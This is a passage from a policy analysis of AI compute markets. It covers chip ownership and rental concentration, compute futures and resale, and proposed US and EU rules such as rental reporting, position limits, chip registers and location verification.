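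Ownership figures don't include the control that comes with a long contract. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips but are among the largest users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX 0.6 million. The estimates have wide ranges, especially for DeepMind, which could have used anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 31% of all chips sold and perhaps 38% of those already running.

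Their share may grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and expand a third faster than everybody else. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The assumed growth rate is close to what happened in 2025, but that is little data for a five-year projection.

Company filings show how much money these contracts tie up. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. CoreWeave, the largest listed neocloud, had $104.2 billion of unbilled contracts in mid-2026 (Fortune, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity*, 2026). By autumn it had about $132.5 billion (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Revenue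 Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss*, 2026), about ten times the revenue it expects for all of 2026.

A few customers hold many of these contracts. According to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), the largest customer provided 30% of revenue at CoreWeave in the September quarter and 33% at its rival Nebius. The filings identify such customers only by letter. Their figures are more reliable than estimates of chip ownership, but converting them from dollars into chips requires knowing the price.

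### Who influences the price

Market share is a rough guide to power over prices. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) gives Amazon 28% of cloud spending, Microsoft 20% and Google 15%. These figures include ordinary cloud services, where customers may have more choice than for AI chips. Carmi Levy, an independent analyst, told Network World that hyperscalers can influence prices, terms and availability because customers have nowhere else to go. His claim is too strong for small orders, since those customers can choose among dozens of neoclouds, but it may be fair for the largest orders.

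Big buyers can move prices too. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the roughly 30% rise in GPU rents in early 2026. If futures succeed, the companies that publish and trade the reference price will also gain influence. Most of these are American, though Kutler notes that Shanghai's government has included compute futures in its plans for the city's financial industry.

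### The case that trading spreads control

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, endorses the idea that a better market would widen access to compute. It says that companies that need large amounts of compute must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which most academics and many startups can't afford, and that spot and forward markets have solved this problem for other goods. It recommends that the standards agency NIST, the White House science office and the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives researchers access to computing, work with industry on a financial market for compute. The recommendation appears in the section on open AI models, which academics and startups can study and adapt without a large company's permission.

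Published prices are the simplest way a market could help. Salmon describes buyers phoning Amazon or CoreWeave for a quote, which makes it hard to shop around. In October, the median advertised H100 rate was 79 cents an hour above the rate for completed rentals. A startup that paid the advertised rate for 64 chips over three months would have spent about $111,000 more than one that knew the going rate and could get it. A developer that rents 50,000 chips already has staff who know the market, so published prices would help it less.

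Hedging could help neoclouds borrow, and they need the help. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that some CoreWeave bonds recently yielded more than 16%. CoreWeave's net interest bill for the September quarter was $846 million, or 23% of revenue. If a neocloud borrows $30,000 for each GPU and its equipment, cutting the interest rate from 16% to 10% would save about 21 cents per GPU-hour, or 7.5% of October's H100 rent. A hyperscaler that pays for chips out of its profits would save much less, so cheaper credit ought to help smaller providers catch up.

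a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* and Carmen Li of Silicon Data, in an interview with Semafor, make much the same argument about lending as Brett Harrison did. The parent firm of a16z crypto led Ornn's latest funding round and Li's company sells a rival index, so both profit if lenders agree.

BCG estimates that a reliable forward curve would save data-centre companies $116 billion in interest on $3.6 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, or about $26 billion a year. That would pay for roughly 3% more capacity. BCG appears to assume that the curve would bring borrowing costs close to those of companies with strong credit ratings, which is optimistic. Lenders also worry that a neocloud will lose a customer that provides a third of its revenue, and a futures contract on H100 rental prices doesn't protect against that loss.

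Resale is the third argument, and the only one in which chips go to a different user. BCG cites a finding by the software company Cast.AI that some companies use as little as 5% of the GPU capacity they own or rent. They keep the unused capacity because running short would be worse. If they could easily sell spare weeks and buy more when needed, they would have less reason to hoard. The leading AI labs probably have much less to spare, so resale would mainly free capacity at ordinary companies. That would suit universities well, since their jobs are usually small.

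### The case that it doesn't

The largest sellers have reasons to stay out of compute trading. Don Wilson of DRW said that hyperscalers benefit from opaque, bundled prices, according to Semafor. Suppose a hyperscaler charges $4 per GPU-hour, including storage and support, while a neocloud charges $3 for the chip alone. A startup can't tell which is cheaper until it knows how much storage and support it will use. If its data is already with the hyperscaler, the fee for moving it out may cancel the saving. A public price for the chip would make it easier for the startup to question the $4 offer.

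Wilson's firm is betting on the futures, but BCG agrees that data-centre companies have had little reason to support open benchmarks. It thinks some may start to support them if transparency lowers their borrowing costs or helps them win customers from more secretive rivals. This seems more likely for neoclouds than for hyperscalers, which borrow more cheaply and have more customers to lose. Even CoreWeave, whose founders used to run energy hedge funds, did not have an active compute-trading desk when Semafor looked. That is a bad sign for the futures, since CoreWeave has the expertise to hedge and enough debt to make hedging worthwhile.

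Lenders also push neoclouds towards large customers. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* objects that neoclouds build large clusters only after one of the big labs has committed for at least three years. There is almost never any capacity left for a university when the cluster opens. CoreWeave's plans for 2027 fit this account. Its chief executive told analysts that most of the money for them would come from customers paying in advance and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. A university can't pay for three years of compute in advance, and a futures market wouldn't change that.

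A better market could even make small buyers worse off in a shortage. A research group with a $100,000 grant can buy about 36,500 H100-hours at October's price. If rents rise by 30%, it can buy 28,100. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. An open auction gives the chips to the highest bidder, while a private seller might set some aside for a university for goodwill or future business. The Action Plan seems to allow for this, because it separately recommends giving researchers access to private companies' computing through the National AI Research Resource. That recommendation is probably the more useful of the two for academics.

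Trading can also create new centres of power. According to Kutler, Carmen Li runs both Silicon Data and Compute Exchange, a marketplace whose data goes into Silicon Data's indices. Wilson co-founded Compute Exchange. Silicon Data's investors include DRW, CME Group's venture arm and Jump, which plans to quote prices for CME's contracts. A small group of connected firms would therefore publish the price, run the exchange and trade on it. Investors in new markets often have several roles, however, and Wilson says the indices draw on many neoclouds and are hard to manipulate.

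The index's accuracy would matter more if physical contracts were also priced from it. BCG suggests pricing long rentals at an index plus a fixed margin, as oil companies do. If contracts as large as CoreWeave's backlog used one index, a 1% error would move $1.3 billion between buyers and sellers. Ornn, which publishes one such index, had eight employees when Semafor wrote about it.

### Who gained when other things became tradable

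Salmon's examples of oil futures and spectrum auctions are about investment, and neither shows that small buyers gained. Spectrum is in some ways a warning. In 1996 the US government held an auction reserved for smaller companies, and the largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion. The government let the winners pay most of the price in instalments over ten years at a favourable interest rate, but NextWave couldn't raise enough from investors to meet its debts and filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

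Airport slots may be a closer parallel to compute, because a slot also expires if nobody uses it. From 1986, airlines could buy and sell the right to take off or land at four crowded US airports. American and United held 66% of the domestic airline slots at Chicago O'Hare that year and 87% ten years later, according to a 1996 report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. A slot was worth more to an airline with a hub there, because it fed passengers to the airline's other flights and kept a competitor out. An AI developer with a huge cluster might also value another thousand linked chips more than a newcomer would. But bankruptcies and mergers explain some of the increase at O'Hare. The number of slots was also fixed, whereas chip makers produce more chips every year.

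The trade in phone minutes is a more encouraging example. Membership of the Arbinet exchange more than doubled between 2005 and 2007, so a busy physical market did attract more companies. The membership figures don't show whether small companies took business from large ones.

### If a tenth of compute were openly traded

Suppose every owner rents out a tenth of its chips on an open market and keeps using the rest. The best possible outcome for dispersal is that thousands of customers rent those chips, each too small to affect the HHI. The table shows how concentrated the use of chips would be at different market sizes, starting from the five largest owners' combined share of 71.25%.

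| Share openly traded | Left with the five largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.3% | 1,239 |
| 3.5% | 68.8% | 1,154 |
| 10% | 64.1% | 1,004 |
| 30% | 49.9% | 607 |
| 50% | 35.6% | 310 |

Perfect competition in an open market of 3.5%, the central estimate for today, would leave the five companies with over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The market would have to grow to about 30%, more than eight times its current size, for their combined share to fall below half. The HHI falls faster than the companies' shares because it squares them, so reporting only the HHI makes the change look bigger.

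The outcome also depends on who rents the chips. If a tenth of them are traded and the five largest companies rent back half of that tenth, their share falls only from 71.3% to 69.1%. If OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the rest, control shifts from hyperscalers to their biggest customers, and startups gain little.

New data centres won't raise the traded share much under current practice. BCG reports that customers commit to about 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built. If the world's AI compute tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, and all the uncommitted 8% of the new capacity went to the open market, the traded share would rise from 3.5% to 6.5%. If this happened every year, the share would level off at 8%.

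Reaching 30% would therefore require companies to release more than a quarter of the capacity they now use themselves or hold under private contracts. Contracts would have to routinely allow resale, and lenders would have to finance clusters without a guaranteed tenant. A long glut could make resale rights routine, since customers with too many chips would demand them. But it would also make these clusters harder to finance, because lenders become more cautious when rents fall.

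Even then, the table measures use, not ownership. Google would still own a quarter of the world's AI compute and could stop renting out its chips when the contracts ended. Cheaper loans could change ownership by helping neoclouds buy more of the chips made each year. So far, though, hyperscalers' share has been rising.

### Would spreading control be safer?

Some researchers see concentrated compute as a danger in itself. Sastry and colleagues warned that governing AI through compute could centralise power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group controlling the most advanced AI could use it to seize power, because it would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate. They recommend giving several independent parties access to the same capabilities, so that each can check the others.

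The opposing view is that every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams that can save time by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding more teams can make a disaster more likely. If each of five developers had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be 4.9%. With 50 developers, it would be 39%. A regulator would also have ten times as many companies to inspect.

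Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different amounts of compute. The 1% figure makes sense only for developers that can train or run very capable models. A university with 64 H100s would need about 125 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation. With access to companies' models, it could still test them for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. Giving a thousand such groups more compute would add many independent checks but few new frontier developers. The main exception is modifying powerful models that anyone can download, which takes far less compute than training them.

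The risks are greater when thousands of linked chips change hands, because the new user may be able to train a frontier model. If such chips go to several established companies that regulators already know, the added competition could well be worth the extra oversight. Anonymous short-term rentals are harder to justify, because they add users whom somebody has to check without creating competitors independent of the hyperscalers.

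## Choosing rules for each kind of compute market

Regulators need to know how people trade compute before choosing rules for it. Checking resellers achieves little in a market with no resale, and limits on futures positions don't control who uses the chips.

### Three states of the market

In a market of private long contracts, owners rent out nearly all their capacity in negotiated deals lasting months or years, and almost nobody trades derivatives. In a market with active derivatives, futures on GPU rents trade heavily, but owners still rent out most capacity privately. In a market with active resale, customers routinely resell capacity to other customers, whether or not futures trade.

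| | Private long contracts | Active derivatives | Active resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The owner usually knows the user, so one good check is enough | No change for users; brokers also check traders | Often only the last reseller knows the user |
| Tracking training runs | A few sellers each see a large part of a run | No direct change; index records may reveal some rentals | Many sellers may each see a small part |
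| Concentration | A few companies own or reserve most chips | Cheaper loans may slowly help neoclouds; index publishers gain influence | More firms use chips, but ownership stays much the same |
| Signs that the market has entered this state | Few public prices, and contracts that restrict transfer | Open futures cover more GPU-hours than a month of the deals behind the index | Standard contracts allow resale, and at least 5% of rented GPU-hours go to somebody other than the owner's customer |

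The cut-offs in the last row are rough suggestions. In early December 2026 the market was still in the first column, with a little resale. By the earlier estimate, resold chips were about 0.7% of rented chips, so that share would have to grow about sevenfold to reach 5%. This could happen before futures are widely traded, since phone minutes traded for years with hardly any derivatives.

US exchanges publish open futures positions every day, so anyone could see an active derivatives market developing, but nobody publishes figures on resale. A regulator that waits for public evidence of resale will probably act too late, so regulators have good reason to start collecting data while most contracts are still private.

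### Six rules and where they work

The costs below are rough guesses.

| Rule | Who acts | What they record | Cost | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register sellers and resellers | Every firm that rents out AI chips | Owners, sites and number of chips | A few hundred dollars a year per firm | Everywhere |
| Report large rentals | The seller or reseller | Both parties, chips, dates, price, right to resell | About $2,000 per report | Private contracts and active derivatives; needs automation under active resale |
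| Make identity follow the capacity | Each reseller, with the owner controlling logins | The user and its parent company | One check per new user, plus software | Active resale |
| Total each customer's use | A government or neutral body | FLOP per customer across all sellers | Several million dollars a year, and some privacy | Mainly active resale |
| Limit futures positions | The exchange and the CFTC | Each trader's contracts | Very little, since exchanges already keep these records | Active derivatives |
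| Suspend delivery in an emergency | A government, through the owner | The order, its reasons and its end date | Nothing until someone uses it, then possibly millions | Everywhere, if somebody knows who the user is |

Registration should come first because it's cheap and the other rules for physical trade depend on it. Somebody has to check the entries, or the register will fill with empty filings, as the phone companies' register did. Small firms could file a shorter form, but small resellers should still have to register.

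Reports of large rentals have a partial precedent in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, which required reports on clusters with fast networks that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That takes about 100,000 H100s, so the order would have covered only the very largest sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the order showed such reporting to be workable, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies tried to hide something.

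*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for adding up each customer's compute use. Cloud companies would calculate every large customer's FLOP from billing and usage records and report the totals twice a year. They would also share information with each other, much as US banks share signs of fraud. But reporting twice a year is too slow. If a developer began a 90-day training run on 1 January, the first-half report would arrive at least three months after the run finished. Monthly totals would give a regulator two chances to ask questions during the run.

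Position limits are relevant only to the futures market. The CFTC's 2020 proposal, *Position Limits for Derivatives*, covered 25 physical commodities but not compute. US limits near a contract's expiry are commonly set at no more than a quarter of the deliverable supply, which is the amount sellers could supply at that time. If owners had 100,000 H100s available for short rentals, they could supply 73 million GPU-hours in a month, equal to 100,000 of CME Group's contracts. One trader could then hold at most 25,000 contracts.

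That would be far too many if the index relied on a small part of the market. If it used deals for 100,000 GPU-hours a day, as in the earlier example, a month of deals would equal about 4,100 contracts, a quarter of which is about 1,000. For a cash-settled contract, the volume of deals behind the index seems a better basis than deliverable supply, because a manipulator would try to influence those deals.

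Regulators already have emergency powers over trading. When the United States embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union in January 1980, the CFTC halted trading in several grain and soybean futures for two days. Halting trading in compute futures might calm a panic, but it wouldn't stop any training runs.

Stopping a run means cutting off a user's access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already suspend accounts routinely. Under active resale, though, if a reseller's eight subtenants shared an account, the owner might have to shut them all out to stop one. An export licence or a sanctions order could provide the legal power to suspend a foreign customer, but it's less clear what would cover an American one. A law creating this power should limit how long a suspension can last and let the customer appeal quickly, because a mistaken order could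 ruin a small company.

### How large a rental should sellers report?

A reporting threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents is a natural starting point because it matches the highest cluster limit in the proposed international agreements. It should apply to all the compute a seller provides to one customer and its affiliates at the same time, so that nobody can avoid it by placing ten orders of 100 chips each.

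There are no public figures on the number of rentals, so the example relies on assumptions:

- Sellers make 1,000 rentals of this size or larger in a year.
- Halving the size doubles the number of rentals.
- Developers use 100 rentals a year for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Of these, 80 are for at least 1,000 chips and another 10 are for 500 to 999.
- Each ordinary customer makes two reportable rentals a year.
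- A report costs $2,000, including the identity check.

| | 1,000 chips | 500 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals reported | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rentals for large training runs caught, out of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Reports on ordinary rentals | 920 | 1,910 |
| Ordinary customers affected | 460 | 955 |
| Total cost | $2 million | $4 million |

Halving the size threshold finds 10 more of the rentals the rule is meant to catch, but more than doubles the number of ordinary customers affected. The first 80 cost $25,000 each to find, compared with $200,000 each for the extra 10.

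The lower reporting threshold still looks better. Renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $5.9 million at October's price, and a $2,000 report would add 0.03%. The November export rule covers rentals of roughly 760 H100s or more, so a 1,000-chip threshold would miss some of the rentals it restricts.

A lower reporting threshold also makes it harder to avoid reports by splitting a run among sellers. A developer that needs 32,500 chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could stay below a 1,000-chip threshold by using 33 sellers. Staying below a 500-chip threshold would take 66 sellers, close to the 77 providers that SemiAnalysis reviewed.

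A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 3,250 chips, so halving the reporting size raises the number of sellers a developer would have to use from four to seven, which is not much of an obstacle. Making the developer use more than 77 would require a reporting size of about 42 chips. Sellers would then file about 24,000 reports a year, nearly all on ordinary customers. Adding up each customer's use works better for smaller runs.

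Active resale would also multiply the reports. If the average rental shortened from a year to a month, the same chips would produce 24,000 reports a year even at the 500-chip size, and sellers would need software that files a report when it issues a login. Before setting any size, a regulator could ask registered sellers for three months of rental counts and use them to replace the guesses above.

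### Checks that stay with the chip

Some checks use the hardware itself, so they work however many contracts separate a chip's owner from its user.

| Check | Technical state in 2026 | Legal status in the US | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Possible with existing technology | No general duty; some foreign data centres with special export approval report their inventories twice a year | Companies can fake serial numbers or sell chips privately |
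| Location verification | Prototype on H100s; Nvidia is developing a version | The Chip Security Act would require some form of it | It shows where a chip is, but not who uses it |
| On-chip attestation | Chips can prove their identity and software; proof about a whole training run needs more research | No general duty | Security flaws, and foreign buyers' fear of outside control |

A chip register would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security could test the register by choosing chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy. Owners already replace chips regularly. In one group of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

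Inspectors can also visit, but companies can deceive them. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas, with real-looking labels and serial numbers, of servers that had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The register may be most useful to a compute regulator for checking sellers' reports. An owner of 4,000 chips has 2.92 million GPU-hours available in a month. If it reports renting out 2 million and using 500,000 itself, the remaining 420,000 should have gone unused. A high electricity bill would be evidence that somebody had used them.

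Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 400 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply proves very little, because the owner can add a delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. The method therefore needs trusted servers close to the chips.

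Locating chips by timing signals costs little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Even $12.5 million is less than a dollar for each AI chip that JPMorgan expected to be shipped in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that he and his colleagues had compared the method with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a follow-up, and say that the timing method has serious limitations.

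One weakness is that someone with physical access might extract a chip's secret key, move the chip to China and let another device answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences instead of by a secret key. The method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip-tracking mandates can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests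 for comment. The company is already developing this kind of location check for its Blackwell chips, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July leaders moved to put three export-control measures aimed at China into the annual defence bill, and that Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills. The Chip Security Act is apparently one of them.

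The March version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require exported chips to have a security mechanism. The department could choose signal timing or "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the objection.

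A chip's location also reveals little about resale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in both cases, so these checks can't replace customer checks. They are still useful against smuggling and for confirming that a cluster is where its owner says it is.

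On-chip attestation could in principle reveal more. An H100 can sign a statement about which software it is running, using a key fixed in the chip at the factory. A developer might one day use this to prove how much compute a training run used without revealing its code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April that the technology suited small jobs on single GPUs better than frontier runs, which use hundreds or thousands of chips. The paper also cites an estimate that building tamper-resistant governance features into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, such chips would become common between 2032 and the end of 2034.

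Some proposals go further and would make chips stop working without permission. *The Closing Window* proposes that future chips should have to prove their location in order to function. The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches or geofencing, according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill. Leaving out these requirements makes sense for now, because whoever controlled a worldwide off-switch would have enormous power over other countries' AI, and someone with a stolen key could disable computers used by hospitals as well as those used by smugglers.

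### Who has the authority

In the United States, the CFTC oversees futures and the exchanges that list them, while the Commerce Department controls exports. Suppose a neocloud in Ohio rents 5,000 GPUs to a startup in Texas under a private two-year contract, and neither company trades futures. The seller has no general duty to report the rental to either agency. The startup might have to report its AI model to a state, but only if it met that state's thresholds.

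The CFTC's request for comment doesn't close this gap, because it creates no new rules or obligations (Baker Botts, *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*, 2026). US futures law also generally excludes contracts in which both sides intend delivery at a later date, so most GPU reservations would probably remain outside the agency's routine oversight even after compute futures begin trading.

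Commerce has the chip expertise but few resources to spare. The administration requested $450 million for the department's export-control bureau in the 2027 budget, and Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully meet the bureau's needs. They suggest using accredited private auditors for much of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

When two agencies share a market, a court can overturn a fine because the wrong agency imposed it. FERC, the energy regulator, fined the trader Brian Hunter $30 million over natural gas futures trades in 2006 that allegedly affected physical prices. In 2013 a federal court threw out the fine because only the CFTC had authority over the futures. A similar dispute could easily arise over compute if someone overpaid for GPU rentals to profit on futures.

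Congress could avoid this by requiring either Commerce or the CFTC to collect reports on physical rentals and share them with the other. Commerce seems the better choice, since the most sensitive questions are about who the customers are and who owns them. To detect manipulation, the CFTC would need to know prices, volumes and who owns each party, but not what anyone was computing.

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates developers of large models, while financial regulators supervise derivatives. EU financial rules already list telecom bandwidth and price indices for services as things a regulated derivative can be based on, so they probably cover a cash-settled compute future. They exclude some rights to receive a service, so it is less certain that they cover a future that delivers GPU time.

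The EU also knows more about its data centres than the United States does. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 400 H100s, must report to an EU database on energy use. The database doesn't list their customers, so the EU would still need a rule on large rentals. Britain relies more on cooperation, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the US, EU and UK approaches all relied on compute figures from companies and had no independent technical way to verify them.

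### Would new rules drive trade abroad or protect large firms?

Futures trading could move abroad quickly, because an offshore exchange needs an index and some traders but no chips. This is a reasonable argument against banning compute futures or delaying them for years, but a weaker one against position limits, since banks and large companies often prefer a well-supervised exchange.

Data centres take years to build, but customers can switch to a foreign one within minutes. Few would do so to avoid a report that costs 0.03% of their rent. A regulator would most want to know about the customers who moved to keep their identity secret. The United States could still reach many of them through export licences for the chips, as the November rule does. If the licence conditions became too strict, foreign buyers might look for other suppliers, though Huawei's output is still tiny next to Nvidia's.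 CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Simple location checks would probably threaten that trust less than off-switches.

Some rules are more likely than others to protect large firms from smaller competitors. A requirement to report rentals of 500 chips or more would mainly affect large sellers, which already have compliance staff. Full customer checks are harder on small neoclouds, unless they can rely on a marketplace's checks. Location checks cost small sellers very little if chip makers pay for the servers that run them. But if Nvidia runs those servers, it will learn where its customers and competitors keep their chips, so an independent operator would be better.

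*The Closing Window* suggests that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from the cloud, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that are easier to track. This is much more likely to entrench large firms, because small buyers would depend on companies that often compete with them. The restriction might be justified if untracked clusters became a serious danger. Until then, a chip register would give governments much of the same information and let a university or startup keep its own machines.
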